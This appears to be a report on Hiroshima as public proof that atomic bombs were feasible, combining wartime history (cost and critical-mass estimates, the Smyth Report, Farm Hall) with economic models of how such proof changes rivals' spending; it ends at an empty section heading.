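# Hiroshima as proof that an atomic bomb could be built, and what such proof does to rivals

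## What was uncertain before August 1945 and what Hiroshima settled

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Sixteen hours later President Harry Truman announced what kind of weapon it was, and on 9 August the United States dropped a second one on Nagasaki. Until that week only a few governments, their laboratory staff and some spies knew that anyone was close to building such a bomb. Many physicists who understood the theory had doubted that one would be built in time for the war, or at all. From 6 August every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, though very few knew how to make one.

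In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2022) counts the feasibility of atomic weapons among the most important secrets of the war. He notes that it was a single bit of information, a yes or a no. The historical question is how learning the answer changed states' priorities and spending.

In this report, a *feasibility proof* is public evidence that something is possible, whether or not it shows how to do it. A *threat signal* is the separate news that a rival has the technology and may use it, which makes having one's own more valuable. The *leader* is the state that succeeds first, a *follower* is a state that tries after learning of that success, and the *lead time* is the interval between the leader's first success and the first follower's. In August 1945 other governments received the feasibility proof and the threat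 signal on the same day, and a good deal of technical information within the week.

### Fission, and why the bomb needed an industry

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found that its nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch soon calculated how much energy this released, and Frisch named the process fission. When a uranium nucleus splits, it also releases neutrons, usually two. If at least one of them splits another nucleus each time, the process sustains itself in a chain reaction. Reactor operators hold the chain reaction steady and draw heat from it. If each fission causes more than one further fission and nothing checks the growth, the result can be a huge explosion.

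Ordinary uranium will not explode in this way. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the US Department of Energy, that uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element whose nuclei hold different numbers of neutrons. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235, which can, makes up about one part in 140. A bomb also needs a minimum quantity of material, the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller lump before they hit anything. The other possible ingredient is plutonium, an artificial element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Uranium-235 and plutonium are the *fissile materials*, and producing them accounted for most of the cost of the first bombs.

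Uranium isotopes are hard to separate because they are chemically identical, so engineers had to sort atoms by a difference in mass of about one percent. According to Gosling, a single laboratory spectrometer, which sorted atoms with a magnetic field, would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235 in 1940. Extracting plutonium from spent uranium by chemical means is easier, but it first requires large reactors and a plant that workers operate by remote control because of the radiation.

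By Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme to build the bomb) spent 60% of its money at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where uranium was separated, 20% at Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium, and 4% at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists designed the bombs. About two thirds of all the money paid for construction.

The United States had spent $1.83 billion on the bomb by the end of August 1945, about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and a working bomb. The government took no serious part for about the first half year, spent about $15 million over the next three years, and spent the rest in the three years from September 1942. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed just over 125,000 people. Atomic Archive's *The Bomb Goes Public* compares its plant, payroll and labour force with those of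 the American car industry.

### Guesses about size and cost

Very little of the basic science was secret. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the American government's public account of the project. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he recalled that physicists everywhere knew by 1940 that neutrons split uranium, that the splitting released more neutrons, that a chain reaction might therefore be explosive, and that uranium-235 was the isotope to use. They understood the principles of every separation method the Americans later adopted. They also expected plutonium to form and to behave much like uranium-235. Nobody knew whether a bomb of practical military value could be built from this knowledge.

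The price of a bomb was the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. Physicists were guessing at both numbers, and an error in one multiplied any error in the other.

The French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate of a critical mass in May 1939, about 40 metric tons, or 12 with a surrounding layer to reflect escaping neutrons. Ord gives these figures as 44 and 13 tons (the same weights in short tons) and mistakenly applies them to uranium-235. As Reed points out in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, Perrin's calculation was for uranium oxide of natural composition, which is useless for a weapon. So the drop in estimates from tons to pounds the following year owed more to a change of material than to better arithmetic.

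Around February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that pure uranium-235 had a critical mass of about 600 grams. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), they told the British government that the critical mass was "about one pound" and that, although they could not reliably estimate the cost of separating the isotope, it was "certainly not prohibitive". *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and traces the error to an exaggerated figure for how readily uranium-235 splits. The 1940 estimate, which was too low by a factor of more than 70, led British officials to set up a committee on the bomb.

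Others were too pessimistic. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, Teller recalled that Niels Bohr, the most respected nuclear physicist of the time, told him, Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 that nobody could collect enough uranium-235 without turning the whole country into a factory. Also in 1939, Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, thought a bomb was unlikely and that he and his colleagues might be chasing "a chimera". When Bohr saw the Manhattan Project, he joked that he had been right. The bomb did require a large industrial effort, but at its height the project took only about 0.4% of American output and 0.2% of the workforce.

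The July 1941 report of the British committee code-named MAUD was the first official judgement that a uranium bomb was practicable. The members wrote that they had begun with more scepticism than belief. Their report, reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), proposed a plant costing about £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime rate, to make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. They thought that would be enough for three bombs a month, with material for the first by the end of 1943. The American plants for uranium-235 cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. But they were making somewhat under a kilogram a day, based on Ord's figures for the Hiroshima bomb and the rate of production at the end of the war.

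American reviewers were more cautious but still greatly underestimated the cost. In May 1941, a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton told the government that a bomb could not come before 1945 and might come much later. In November, after reading the British findings, Compton's group put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separation at $50–100 million. The actual cost was almost nine times the top of that range. Their estimate of time was much more accurate. According to the text at the National Security Archive, they expected bombs in significant quantity within three or four years, given "all possible effort", and Hiroshima was bombed three years and nine months later.

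No government could cheaply find out whether an atomic bomb would work because, as the MAUD committee wrote, "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale." A lump of uranium-235 smaller than the critical mass does not explode at all, and a government had to build most of the factory before it could collect a full critical mass. It therefore had to spend nearly all the money before it had an answer.

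People inside the project had doubts almost until the end. Smyth finished his account in the weeks before the first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. He wrote in its last chapter, available as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *General Summary*, that he and his colleagues did not know how effective the first explosion would be. He also wrote that many scientists had at first hoped to discover some principle that made atomic bombs impossible for everyone, including Germany, and had lost that hope only gradually.

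### Where six countries stood in mid-1945

The news of Hiroshima reached states in very different positions. The summary below follows Gosling and Ord.

- The United States had its production plants running and, after the July test, knew that its plutonium bomb worked.
- Britain had led on theory in 1941 but could not afford a full project while fighting for survival, and its scientists were working at every Manhattan Project site.
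- Germany was little nearer to a weapon than at the start of the war. Its last reactor experiment came close to a sustained chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.
- Japan had built several cyclotrons, machines for accelerating particles, but as materials ran short the bomb research could not keep a high priority.
- The Soviet Union had a modest programme, with about 20 scientists in 1943, which was growing and had copious help from spies in Britain and America.
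- France had been among the leaders on chain reactions until the German occupation of June 1940, and had no bomb project.

### What people learned between 6 and 12 August

In *Statement by the President Announcing the Use of the A-Bomb at Hiroshima*, Truman (1945) told the public that one bomb had exploded with more power than 20,000 tons of TNT. Ord puts the figure at about 13,000 tons, but the error made no difference to the proof that an atomic bomb could be built. Ord puts the immediate deaths at about 70,000 and the total after five months at 140,000. Truman also said that such bombs were in production, that more powerful ones were in development, and that the United States would destroy Japan's docks, factories and communications. He did not disclose the size of the arsenal, which held two bombs that week.

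Truman was surprisingly open about the effort to build the bomb. His *White House Press Release on Hiroshima* (1945) described two great plants and many smaller works, 125,000 people employed at the peak of construction, and workers who had been there for two and a half years without knowing what they made. He said the United States had spent $2 billion on "the greatest scientific gamble in history — and won," but he declined to disclose the technical processes of production. A companion release the same day by Secretary of War Henry Stimson, *Stimson Press Release* (1945), named leading scientists and the sites where they had worked.

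The technical part followed on 12 August, when the War Department issued Smyth's account as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, commonly known as the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had commissioned it in 1944, and Smyth worked on it without knowing whether anyone would publish it. Some officials wanted it released because they thought citizens could not debate atomic policy without facts. The people in charge of secrecy also wanted it released, because with so many employees about to go home they thought something was bound to leak, and an official account would set the limit on what anyone could say. Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, checked the draft paragraph by paragraph against written rules, and Truman made the final decision to release it after the two bombings.

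Smyth (1945) wrote *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens. He gave whole chapters to producing plutonium and to separating uranium, both by gaseous diffusion (forcing a uranium gas through very fine barriers) and electromagnetically. He also wrote that the processes the Americans had chosen had worked and that several others could probably be made to work. He left out a great deal, including, as he wrote in 1962, the nature of the diffusion plant's barriers and an unexpected absorption of neutrons that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Ord adds a third omission, the technique that made the plutonium bomb possible. He also notes that a sentence on the reactor problem slipped into the first printing. The editors cut it from the second, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the gap.

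Sorted by kind, the disclosures of that week look like this.

| What people learned | How they learned it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A fission bomb explodes | The bombings and Truman's statement | Feasibility proof |
| One bomb can wreck a city | Hiroshima, then Nagasaki | Feasibility proof, and part of the threat |
| $2 billion is enough | Truman's statement | Feasibility proof (a ceiling on cost) |
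| About three years of full effort is enough | Truman's statement, the Smyth Report | Feasibility proof (a ceiling on time) |
| Gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium reactors all succeeded | The Smyth Report | Technical information |
| The United States has such bombs, is making more and will use them | Truman's statement, then Nagasaki | Threat signal |

Some of these labels are arguable. The destruction of a city belongs under feasibility because the open question before August 1945 was whether an atomic bomb would have practical military value, and a weak explosion would not have settled it. But photographs of the destruction also frightened people. Smyth himself linked feasibility to fear in the last chapter of his report, where he warned that an "ostensibly friendly power" might destroy a country's major cities overnight.

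The list of successful routes is also hard to classify, because learning that gaseous diffusion works is itself a small proof of feasibility. This report treats the list as technical information because a follower could use it to decide where to put its engineers, which it could not do from the explosion alone.

The American figures for cost and time are ceilings, because the Americans did not know which method would succeed and paid for several at once. The uranium-235 side of the project cost about three times as much as the plutonium side and produced fewer bombs, so a follower content with plutonium could plan on spending a good deal less than $2 billion, and would also have fewer dead ends to pay for. But the ceilings held for a country with the world's largest economy, unbombed factories, and many of Europe's best physicists, who had fled there from Hitler. The programme cost about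 0.75% of one year's American output. The same $2 billion was a far heavier burden for a ruined or much smaller economy, and Truman's figure did not guarantee that such a country could build a bomb at any price.

The proof, the threat and the list of routes all emerged within six days, so timing is of little use in separating their effects. A government that raised its atomic budget later in August might have been responding to any of them. Differences between states are better evidence, because some had known most of the technical story before the public did, and some had less reason than others to fear an American bomb.

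### "The greatest secret"

That autumn the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group of scientists who had worked on the bomb, issued a statement while still under Army security rules. Time reported that they declared "the greatest secret" about the bomb had been that it could be built. They expected other countries to have bombs in two to five years.

People who repeat this claim tend to stop at the first sentence. The Chicago scientists also said that the Smyth Report had "revealed the most essential secret" by describing the path that development had to follow, and that trained staff could follow any route in the report and rediscover the rest step by step. So they named two secrets, that a bomb was possible and the path to building one, and did not really say which mattered more. Their forecast of two to five years rested on both.

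Truman made a related point in a message to Congress at about the same time. He said scientists were practically unanimous that the essential theoretical knowledge was already widely known, and that they largely agreed foreign research could catch up with American theory in time. His point concerned theory rather than building the plants. Time wrote that once the manufacturing secret was out, the one remaining American advantage would be vast facilities and engineering skill.

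Smyth put the claim most plainly, though not until 1962. "This was the great disclosure," he wrote of Hiroshima, "an atomic bomb could be made." He argued that any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually build one once it knew this and the basic principles. He thought it impossible to measure how much other countries had gained from published American information or from spying, but judged that neither had probably mattered much compared with knowing the principles and being certain of success. He pointed to the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built very quickly even though the United States never released official information about it.

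These witnesses knew the project from the inside, but they also had positions to defend. The Chicago group feared that a policy of secrecy would stifle free research, and it suited them to argue that few secrets remained. Smyth was defending his own report against the charge that it had revealed too much. His hydrogen bomb example shows that a rival can succeed without official publications, but it does not separate the effect of knowing that a thing is possible from the effects of spying or competence. The forecast of two to five years was right for the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949, but too short for Britain, which took until 1952, and France, which took until 1960.

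The claim also leaves out how much doubt each listener still had. The members of the MAUD committee were already convinced in 1941 that the principle was correct. For them, the news from Hiroshima was mostly about the cost, since the Americans had spent more than 40 times the committee's estimate on the uranium plants alone.

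## How proof of feasibility changes a decision to spend

A government that knows a bomb is possible still has to decide whether to pay for one. The decision depends on the chance that the project will work (p), how much a bomb would be worth to the government (V), and what the attempt costs (C). The government spends C whether or not the project works but gets V only if it does, so the average benefit is pV, and the simplest rule is to spend only if pV is more than C.

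In an invented case, a bomb project costs $3 billion, a bomb would be worth $20 billion, and the government's scientists put the chance of success at one in ten. Then pV is $2 billion, less than the cost, so the government should not build. If another country explodes a bomb, p rises to nearly 1 and pV to nearly $20 billion, so the government should build. If no bomb has exploded but the government has become so afraid of a neighbour that it values a bomb at $40 billion, pV is $4 billion and it should also build, even though its scientists still put the chance of success at one in ten.

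| Situation | p | V | pV | C | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Has seen proof | about 1 | 20 | about 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Doubtful but frightened | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Has seen proof, little use for a bomb | about 1 | 2 | about 2 | 3 | No |

The last government should not build a bomb even though it knows that the bomb works, because a bomb is worth less to that country than it costs. Proof also makes no difference to a government that was already confident enough to build. With a cost of 3 and a value of 20, the break-even chance of success is 15%, so a government that put the chance at 50% before Hiroshima already had reason to build, if it could find the money. Proof matters most to governments that badly want a bomb but doubt they can get one.

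### Telling belief from fear

Historians can find out what a government spent, but rarely p and V, which were rough impressions held by a few ministers and scientists. A government may well spend the same amount whether it builds because it has seen proof or because it is frightened, so a jump in spending does not by itself show whether belief or fear caused it.

Proof that a bomb can be built also gives governments more reason to fear one another. The proof reaches all of them, so each has to expect its neighbours to start building, which makes a bomb of its own more valuable. This would have happened even if everyone had trusted the United States completely. The leader's spending is another clue to what a bomb is worth. *Fighting for Lemons*, a theoretical study of contests with several rounds, points out that losing a round is partly good news, because the loser learns that its rival values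 the prize highly. A government that had never given atomic weapons much thought might likewise have reasoned that the United States would not have spent $2 billion on a useless weapon in the middle of a war.

The best evidence comes from cases where fear of a rival or proof of feasibility changed without the other. In the Manhattan Project, fear came long before proof. Albert Einstein signed the 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the bomb. Ord quotes him as saying after the war that if he had known Germany would fail he "would have done nothing." *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, points out that Germany had decided against a large bomb project in 1942. It also cites the American missile build-up of 1957–62, which was a response to an expected Soviet build-up that Moscow had decided against in 1958. The Americans already knew that missiles worked and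 were worried about how many the Soviet Union had, so proof of feasibility cannot explain much of that spending.

The effect of fear is harder to isolate in the Manhattan Project, because the British had also raised American confidence in the bomb in 1941. Ord describes a smaller episode that shows it more clearly. After the first American reactor ran in late 1942, scientists on the project worried that Germany might have had one for years and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of them had begun theoretical work on such poisons. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it, even though the poisons were as feasible as before.

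Cold fusion shows that belief can drive research without much fear. Hussain recounts in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* that two University of Utah scientists announced in 1989, on the strength of a single experiment, that they had produced fusion energy at room temperature. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most of them failed, and research tapered off to a low level. Nobody had threatened these laboratories, but their effort rose when they thought cold fusion was possible and fell when they changed their minds. Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, which convinced people without having to be repeated, the Utah announcement was proof only to people who trusted it.

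By the same reasoning, a state that already believed before August 1945 that an atomic bomb could be built, and spent more afterward, was probably responding to the threat or to news about the cost. A state that spent more with no enemy in view was probably responding mostly to the proof.

### When nobody knows the price

So far the government has known what the project would cost, which in 1945 most governments did not, even roughly.

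Suppose a government is sure a bomb can be built, and thinks it would cost between $0.1 billion and $100 billion. Suppose it also considers each tenfold step equally likely, so that the cost is as likely to fall between $0.1 billion and $1 billion as between $1 billion and $10 billion or between $10 billion and $100 billion. This is a log-uniform distribution. Its mean, for a range from a to b, is (b − a)/ln(b/a), which here is 99.9/6.91, or about $14.5 billion. The median is only about $3.2 billion, but the very expensive possibilities pull up the mean.

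Then the government learns that somebody has done it for $2 billion. It can now rule out any cost above $2 billion, and the mean of the remaining possibilities is 1.9/3.00, or about $0.63 billion. If a bomb is worth $10 billion to this government, the project looked like a bad buy before the news and now looks like a very good one. The government never doubted that a bomb was possible, so this change comes entirely from what it learned about the price.

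The figure of $0.63 billion is probably too low. It comes from treating American spending only as an upper limit, as if the true cost could just as well have been $0.2 billion. But if a bomb had been that cheap, the Americans would probably have finished for well under $2 billion, even while paying for several methods at once. A sensible follower would have planned to spend between $0.63 billion and $2 billion.

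A follower's costs could also be higher than the leader's. According to Ord, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, so other countries had to find their own or mine poorer deposits. Scientists were even scarcer. Research took only 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget, but no other country could have hired equally good physicists at any salary in the time available. About half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others had cited before 1933 had emigrated. If everything costs a follower three times as much, its ceiling is $6 billion and its average estimate is about $1.9 billion. The news has still reduced its estimate by the same proportion. But if the follower does not know how large its disadvantage is, it has no firm ceiling.

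### Ord's comparison with an auction

The calculation above assumed that a government, once it starts, pays whatever the bomb turns out to cost, but real governments set limits. In Ord's description, a government commits some amount of money, and if the amount is too small, it loses the money and gets no weapon. He compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize, and to a war of attrition, in which rivals keep paying until one gives up. In his view, the "single bit of information" that a bomb was feasible mattered so much because governments could then be sure that their spending would produce a weapon, and increase it.

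We can test this with the invented costs above. Suppose a government must commit its whole budget B in advance. Under the log-uniform distribution, the chance that B is enough is ln(B/0.1)/ln(1000). The government wants to maximize V times that chance, minus B, where V is the value it places on a bomb. The best budget is V/ln(1000), about a seventh of V. If the government values a bomb at $10 billion, it should commit about $1.45 billion, which gives it a 39% chance of success. Once it learns that $2 billion was enough for the Americans, and if its own costs would match theirs, it should commit $2 billion and be certain of success. Its budget rises by less than 40% and its chance of a bomb more than doubles, so Ord is right in this case.

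But a government that values a bomb at $20 billion would have committed $2.9 billion before the news, for a 49% chance of getting one. After the news it needs only $2 billion, so it spends less. In this example, the proof reduces spending by governments that value a bomb at more than about $14 billion, while leading those below that value that had planned to spend little to spend more.

The comparison with an all-pay auction partly fails because such an auction has one prize, and the price of winning it depends on what the other bidders offer. Any number of states could build a bomb, and the cost depended on physics and engineering. American spending did not raise that cost for anyone else, apart from the ore that the Americans and British had bought up. Governments that heard the news from Hiroshima learned how much they needed to spend, whereas bidders who hear that somebody else has won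 an auction should stop bidding. Building a bomb was more like meeting a secret reserve price than outbidding rivals. The news was also more than "a single bit", since Truman gave the cost and the time as well.

Ord cites as evidence the Soviet Union's decisions to scale up its programme in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima. In 1942 nobody, including the Americans, had proof that a bomb could be built, but Soviet spies had reported early that year that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on one. Dong's model fits this rather well. In it, a well-informed player can encourage a less informed one just by continuing to work hard, because the effort is a sign of optimism. But the spies' report was also alarming. Hiroshima likewise provided both proof and a threat, so neither episode isolates the effect that Ord wants to show.

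### Giving up on something possible

A government can also learn from its own lack of success. The standard model for this is the exponential bandit, named after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that may never pay out. *Contracts for Experimentation*, by Halac, Kartik and Liu, sets out the simplest version for a worker and an employer. Each period of work costs a fixed amount, success is possible only if the project is feasible, and the work ends with the first success.

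In continuous time, work costs c a year. If the project is feasible, success arrives at random at a rate λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. If it is not feasible, success never comes. The government cannot tell a slow project from an impossible one, but each year without a result makes the impossible more likely. Starting from a belief p₀, its belief after t years without success is

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^(−λt)).

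If the government's belief is p, its work has a success rate of pλ per year, so a year's work at that rate is worth about pλV. The government should stop when this value falls to c, which happens when p falls to p* = c/(λV).

Suppose the government starts by giving the project an even chance of being feasible, λ is 0.2 a year (an average wait of five years), the prize is worth 15 and a year's work costs 1. Then p* is 1/(0.2 × 15), or one third. If the project has not succeeded after about 3.5 years, belief falls from one half to one third and the government closes it. A feasible project has exactly a one-half chance of being closed before it succeeds. *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, by Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, gives the same warning about innovation contests, where doubt may drive people out even when the goal is within reach.

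Now suppose a rival succeeds. The government's belief that the project is feasible rises to 1. A year's work is then worth 3 and costs 1, so the government restarts. It can expect to work for five years and gain 15 − 5 = 10. When it first started, with an even chance that the project was feasible and the option of stopping, it valued the whole project at less than 0.8.

Fear can also restart the project. If V doubles to 30, the stopping point drops to one sixth, and a government that had given up at one third resumes work. But it will stop again after about 4.6 more years without success, because each failure still lowers its estimate of the chance that a bomb can be built. After proof, failure no longer has that effect, and the government has no reason to stop as long as λV is more than c. How long a programme continues without success may therefore be better evidence of belief in the bomb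 than how suddenly it began, although a government that is frightened enough will also keep going for a long time.

Firms behave in much the same way when they compete. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, modelled firms that do not know how easy an innovation is. As time passes without success, they grow pessimistic, cut their research and may give up. With more competitors, each firm tends to work harder at any given level of belief, but its belief also changes at a different speed, so the overall effect is unclear. Hussain, who solved a version of the model exactly, found that firms grow pessimistic faster when they have more rivals, and that a firm's research effort equals its belief that the innovation is possible multiplied by the effort it would make if it were certain. If doubling the effort takes four times the money, as he assumes, spending rises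 with the square of belief. A firm that gives a project one chance in ten then spends a hundredth of what it would spend if it were sure. This shows how a programme could stay tiny while its feasibility is in doubt and grow enormously once the doubt has gone.

The bandit model suits research better than construction. In 1943 the Americans had no bomb because they had not finished the factories, so a year without an explosion was no evidence that a bomb could not be built. The model better describes the small programmes elsewhere, whose scientists had to justify each year's funding with few results.

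### Letting someone else find out

If a rival's success would settle whether a bomb can be built, a government might do best to wait for it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models several players who face the same uncertain option and see one another's results. Without news they all gradually become more pessimistic, and one player's breakthrough convinces everyone at once. Because each player can learn from the others' trials without running its own, together they try too little. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, they give up at exactly the point where a lone player would, although they would do better as a group if they carried on.

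Suppose a leader is certain not to give up before it succeeds. With the numbers used above, there is an even chance that a bomb is possible, and if it is, a follower that waits can expect to gain 10 after the leader succeeds. Waiting is therefore worth 5 to the follower, against less than 0.8 for starting on its own. This comparison leaves out the harm from delay and the damage the leader could do with its bomb in the meantime, which a country at war with the leader could hardly ignore.

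The hope of persuading others also gives no one a reason to go first in this model. Economists call it an "encouragement effect" when a player experiments longer than it would alone because its results may bring in others whose work will then be useful to it. Keller and colleagues point out that their model has no such effect. A player can bring others in only by succeeding, and once it has succeeded it has nothing left to learn from them. This is consistent with Hiroshima, where the leader's success encouraged followers whether or not the leader wanted it to. Keller and Rady, in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, did find an encouragement effect in a model where successes come at either a high or a low rate, so a single success does not reveal which rate is the true one.

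Keeping results secret can also lead rivals to experiment more. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) studies players who see one another's work but not the results. In its model, a player may hide its lack of success to keep the other one trying, and the players always experiment more than they would if all results were public. The American project fits this model only loosely, since it tried to hide the work as well. But its secrecy kept foreign governments from following its setbacks, so those setbacks could not discourage them.

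### When a rival's success puts others off

In many races, a leader's success is bad news for its rivals. The classic case is a patent race, where the first to make the discovery takes the prize and the others have wasted their money. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that if followers cannot leapfrog the leader, even a tiny lead can make them drop out. If the work has several stages and a follower can overtake, the race continues. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a milder effect in a two-stage race, where the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder if the follower catches up.

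These models assumed that the innovation was possible. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption, so a rival's progress affects a firm in two ways. It puts the firm behind, but it also suggests that the project may be easier than the firm had thought. As Choi puts it, "If you can do that, why not me?" If the second effect is large enough, the follower speeds up, whereas in the earlier models it slowed down or quit.

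In a simple version of the trade-off, with p defined as above, let V₁ be what the result is worth to a follower while nobody has it, and V₂ what it is worth once the leader has it. The news changes the project's value to the follower from pV₁ to V₂, so it makes the project more attractive if V₂/V₁ is greater than p. A follower who gave the project one chance in ten is encouraged even if the leader's success removes 80% of the result's value, while one who was already 90% confident is discouraged by any loss above 10%. In both cases, the follower should build only if V₂ exceeds the cost.

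Proof that an innovation is feasible therefore deters followers more than it encourages them when the first to succeed takes nearly everything, followers cannot overtake, and they already had little doubt that it could be done. Competition for a single prize also raises the confidence that firms need before they enter. In Hussain's model, with an entry cost of 3 and a prize of 20, two firms will both enter only if they think the innovation has at least a 45% chance of working, three times the 15% threshold under the simple rule.

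Contest designers face the same trade-off. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, note that news of a competitor's progress reduces doubt about feasibility but can make those who are behind work less. They suggest intermediate awards as one remedy. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Contests for Experimentation*, found that if the winner takes the whole prize, the organiser does best to announce any success at once, and that if every success is public, the winner should take the whole prize. But sharing the prize and not announcing each success at once can together produce more innovation.

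The bomb was an unusual prize because other states could still build one after the first state had succeeded. The United States already had the monopoly, but a second state could still gain the ability to answer an American threat with one of its own. For a state that feared the United States, this ability was probably worth more after Hiroshima than before, so V₂ may have been larger than V₁. In that case, both the proof that a bomb could be built and the fear of American bombs strengthened the case for spending. For a state under American protection, a bomb of its own could be worth much less.

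A follower can also speed up without learning anything about feasibility. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, modeled firms that build up knowledge as they work, and found that under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up. So even if a country with nothing to fear from the leader speeds up its work right after the leader's success, it may be that no one there had doubted the project was feasible.

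## How knowing that a thing works shortens the technical search

Physicists who know that a bomb is possible stop arguing about whether it can work and carry on after failed experiments. They also have reason to distrust any earlier result that seemed to rule it out.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared science to codebreaking in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. A codebreaker most needs to know that the message is not gibberish, because senders sometimes mix in meaningless strings to waste their opponents' time. A scientist may likewise spend years on a problem that has no solution. Wiener therefore thought that the most important fact anyone could disclose about atomic explosives was that they existed. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer."

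Wiener gave no evidence for this figure and did not explain whether it measured time, effort or money. The only delay he estimated in the chapter arose during the war, when three secret military projects ran into the same type of equation and secrecy kept them from sharing the solution. He put that delay at six months to a year, and probably much more. It is a different kind of delay, because those teams lacked the solution itself, which is worth more than knowing that one exists.

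Fifty per cent is much too high an estimate for the whole bomb project. Research was such a small part of the Manhattan Project's budget that halving the research would have saved only 4% of the money. It might have saved a larger share of the time, because engineers cannot finish designing a plant until researchers have settled on a process.

Researchers could test Wiener's claim on a small scale by giving two groups the same hard problems, some of them insoluble, and telling only one group which problems had solutions. The difference in how often and how quickly the groups solved the solvable ones would measure the effect Wiener guessed at. He cited no such experiment.

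### Why old failures become worth rechecking

Part of the effect is simple probability. Suppose there are five possible methods, and researchers think there is an even chance that exactly one of them works and an even chance that none does. They test all five, using a test that misses a working method one time in five. If all five tests fail, the chance that any method works drops from one half to one sixth, or one in thirty for each method, and most laboratories would give up.

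Then a rival succeeds with one of the five methods the researchers had tested and rejected. The researchers now know that one of their tests was wrong, and each method has a one in five chance of being the one they missed. That is six times the earlier chance, so it makes sense to repeat the old experiments. But the researchers still do not know which to repeat first, and if the rival instead used a sixth method, the researchers may repeat all five for nothing.

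### Farm Hall, 6 August 1945

From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations (Europhysics News, 2007). They included Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the most influential scientist in the German nuclear programme. According to Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics*, the group believed it was far ahead of the Allies. The scientists had no laboratory and no American documents, so their conversations show fairly directly how a few public announcements affected experts who had doubted the bomb.

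German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* reproduces the British report on that evening and the following day. Shortly before dinner, the officer in charge, Major T. H. Rittner, told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner. Heisenberg replied, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." He asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When he heard that it had not, he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. Hahn had expected a bomb to take another twenty years.

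The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker came close to Wiener's idea at the same dinner. He said that if the bomb was easy and the Allies knew it, then they also knew that the Germans would soon work out how to make one if they kept at it.

At nine o'clock the group heard the official announcement, and the conversation turned to how the Allies had done it. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, suggested magnetic separation with huge numbers of mass spectrographs, or else a photochemical process. Over dinner, Karl Wirtz, an expert on isotope separation, had already bet on diffusion. The Americans had used both magnetic separation and diffusion. Wirtz had also thought it unlikely that they had obtained plutonium from a reactor, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later was a plutonium bomb.

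None of these methods was new to the group. The size of the American effort, as well as the explosion, seems to have made them believable. Massed spectrographs were hopeless for a small laboratory, but Heisenberg accepted Harteck's idea of using them because, he said, the Americans seemed to have worked on that scale, with 180,000 people.

The physicists also talked about the danger of being wrong. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, who had worked on isotope separation, thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all its physicists would have had their heads cut off. Once a bomb has been shown to work, a scientist can recommend a large project without staking his reputation, or his life, on its being possible.

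### Heisenberg's calculation

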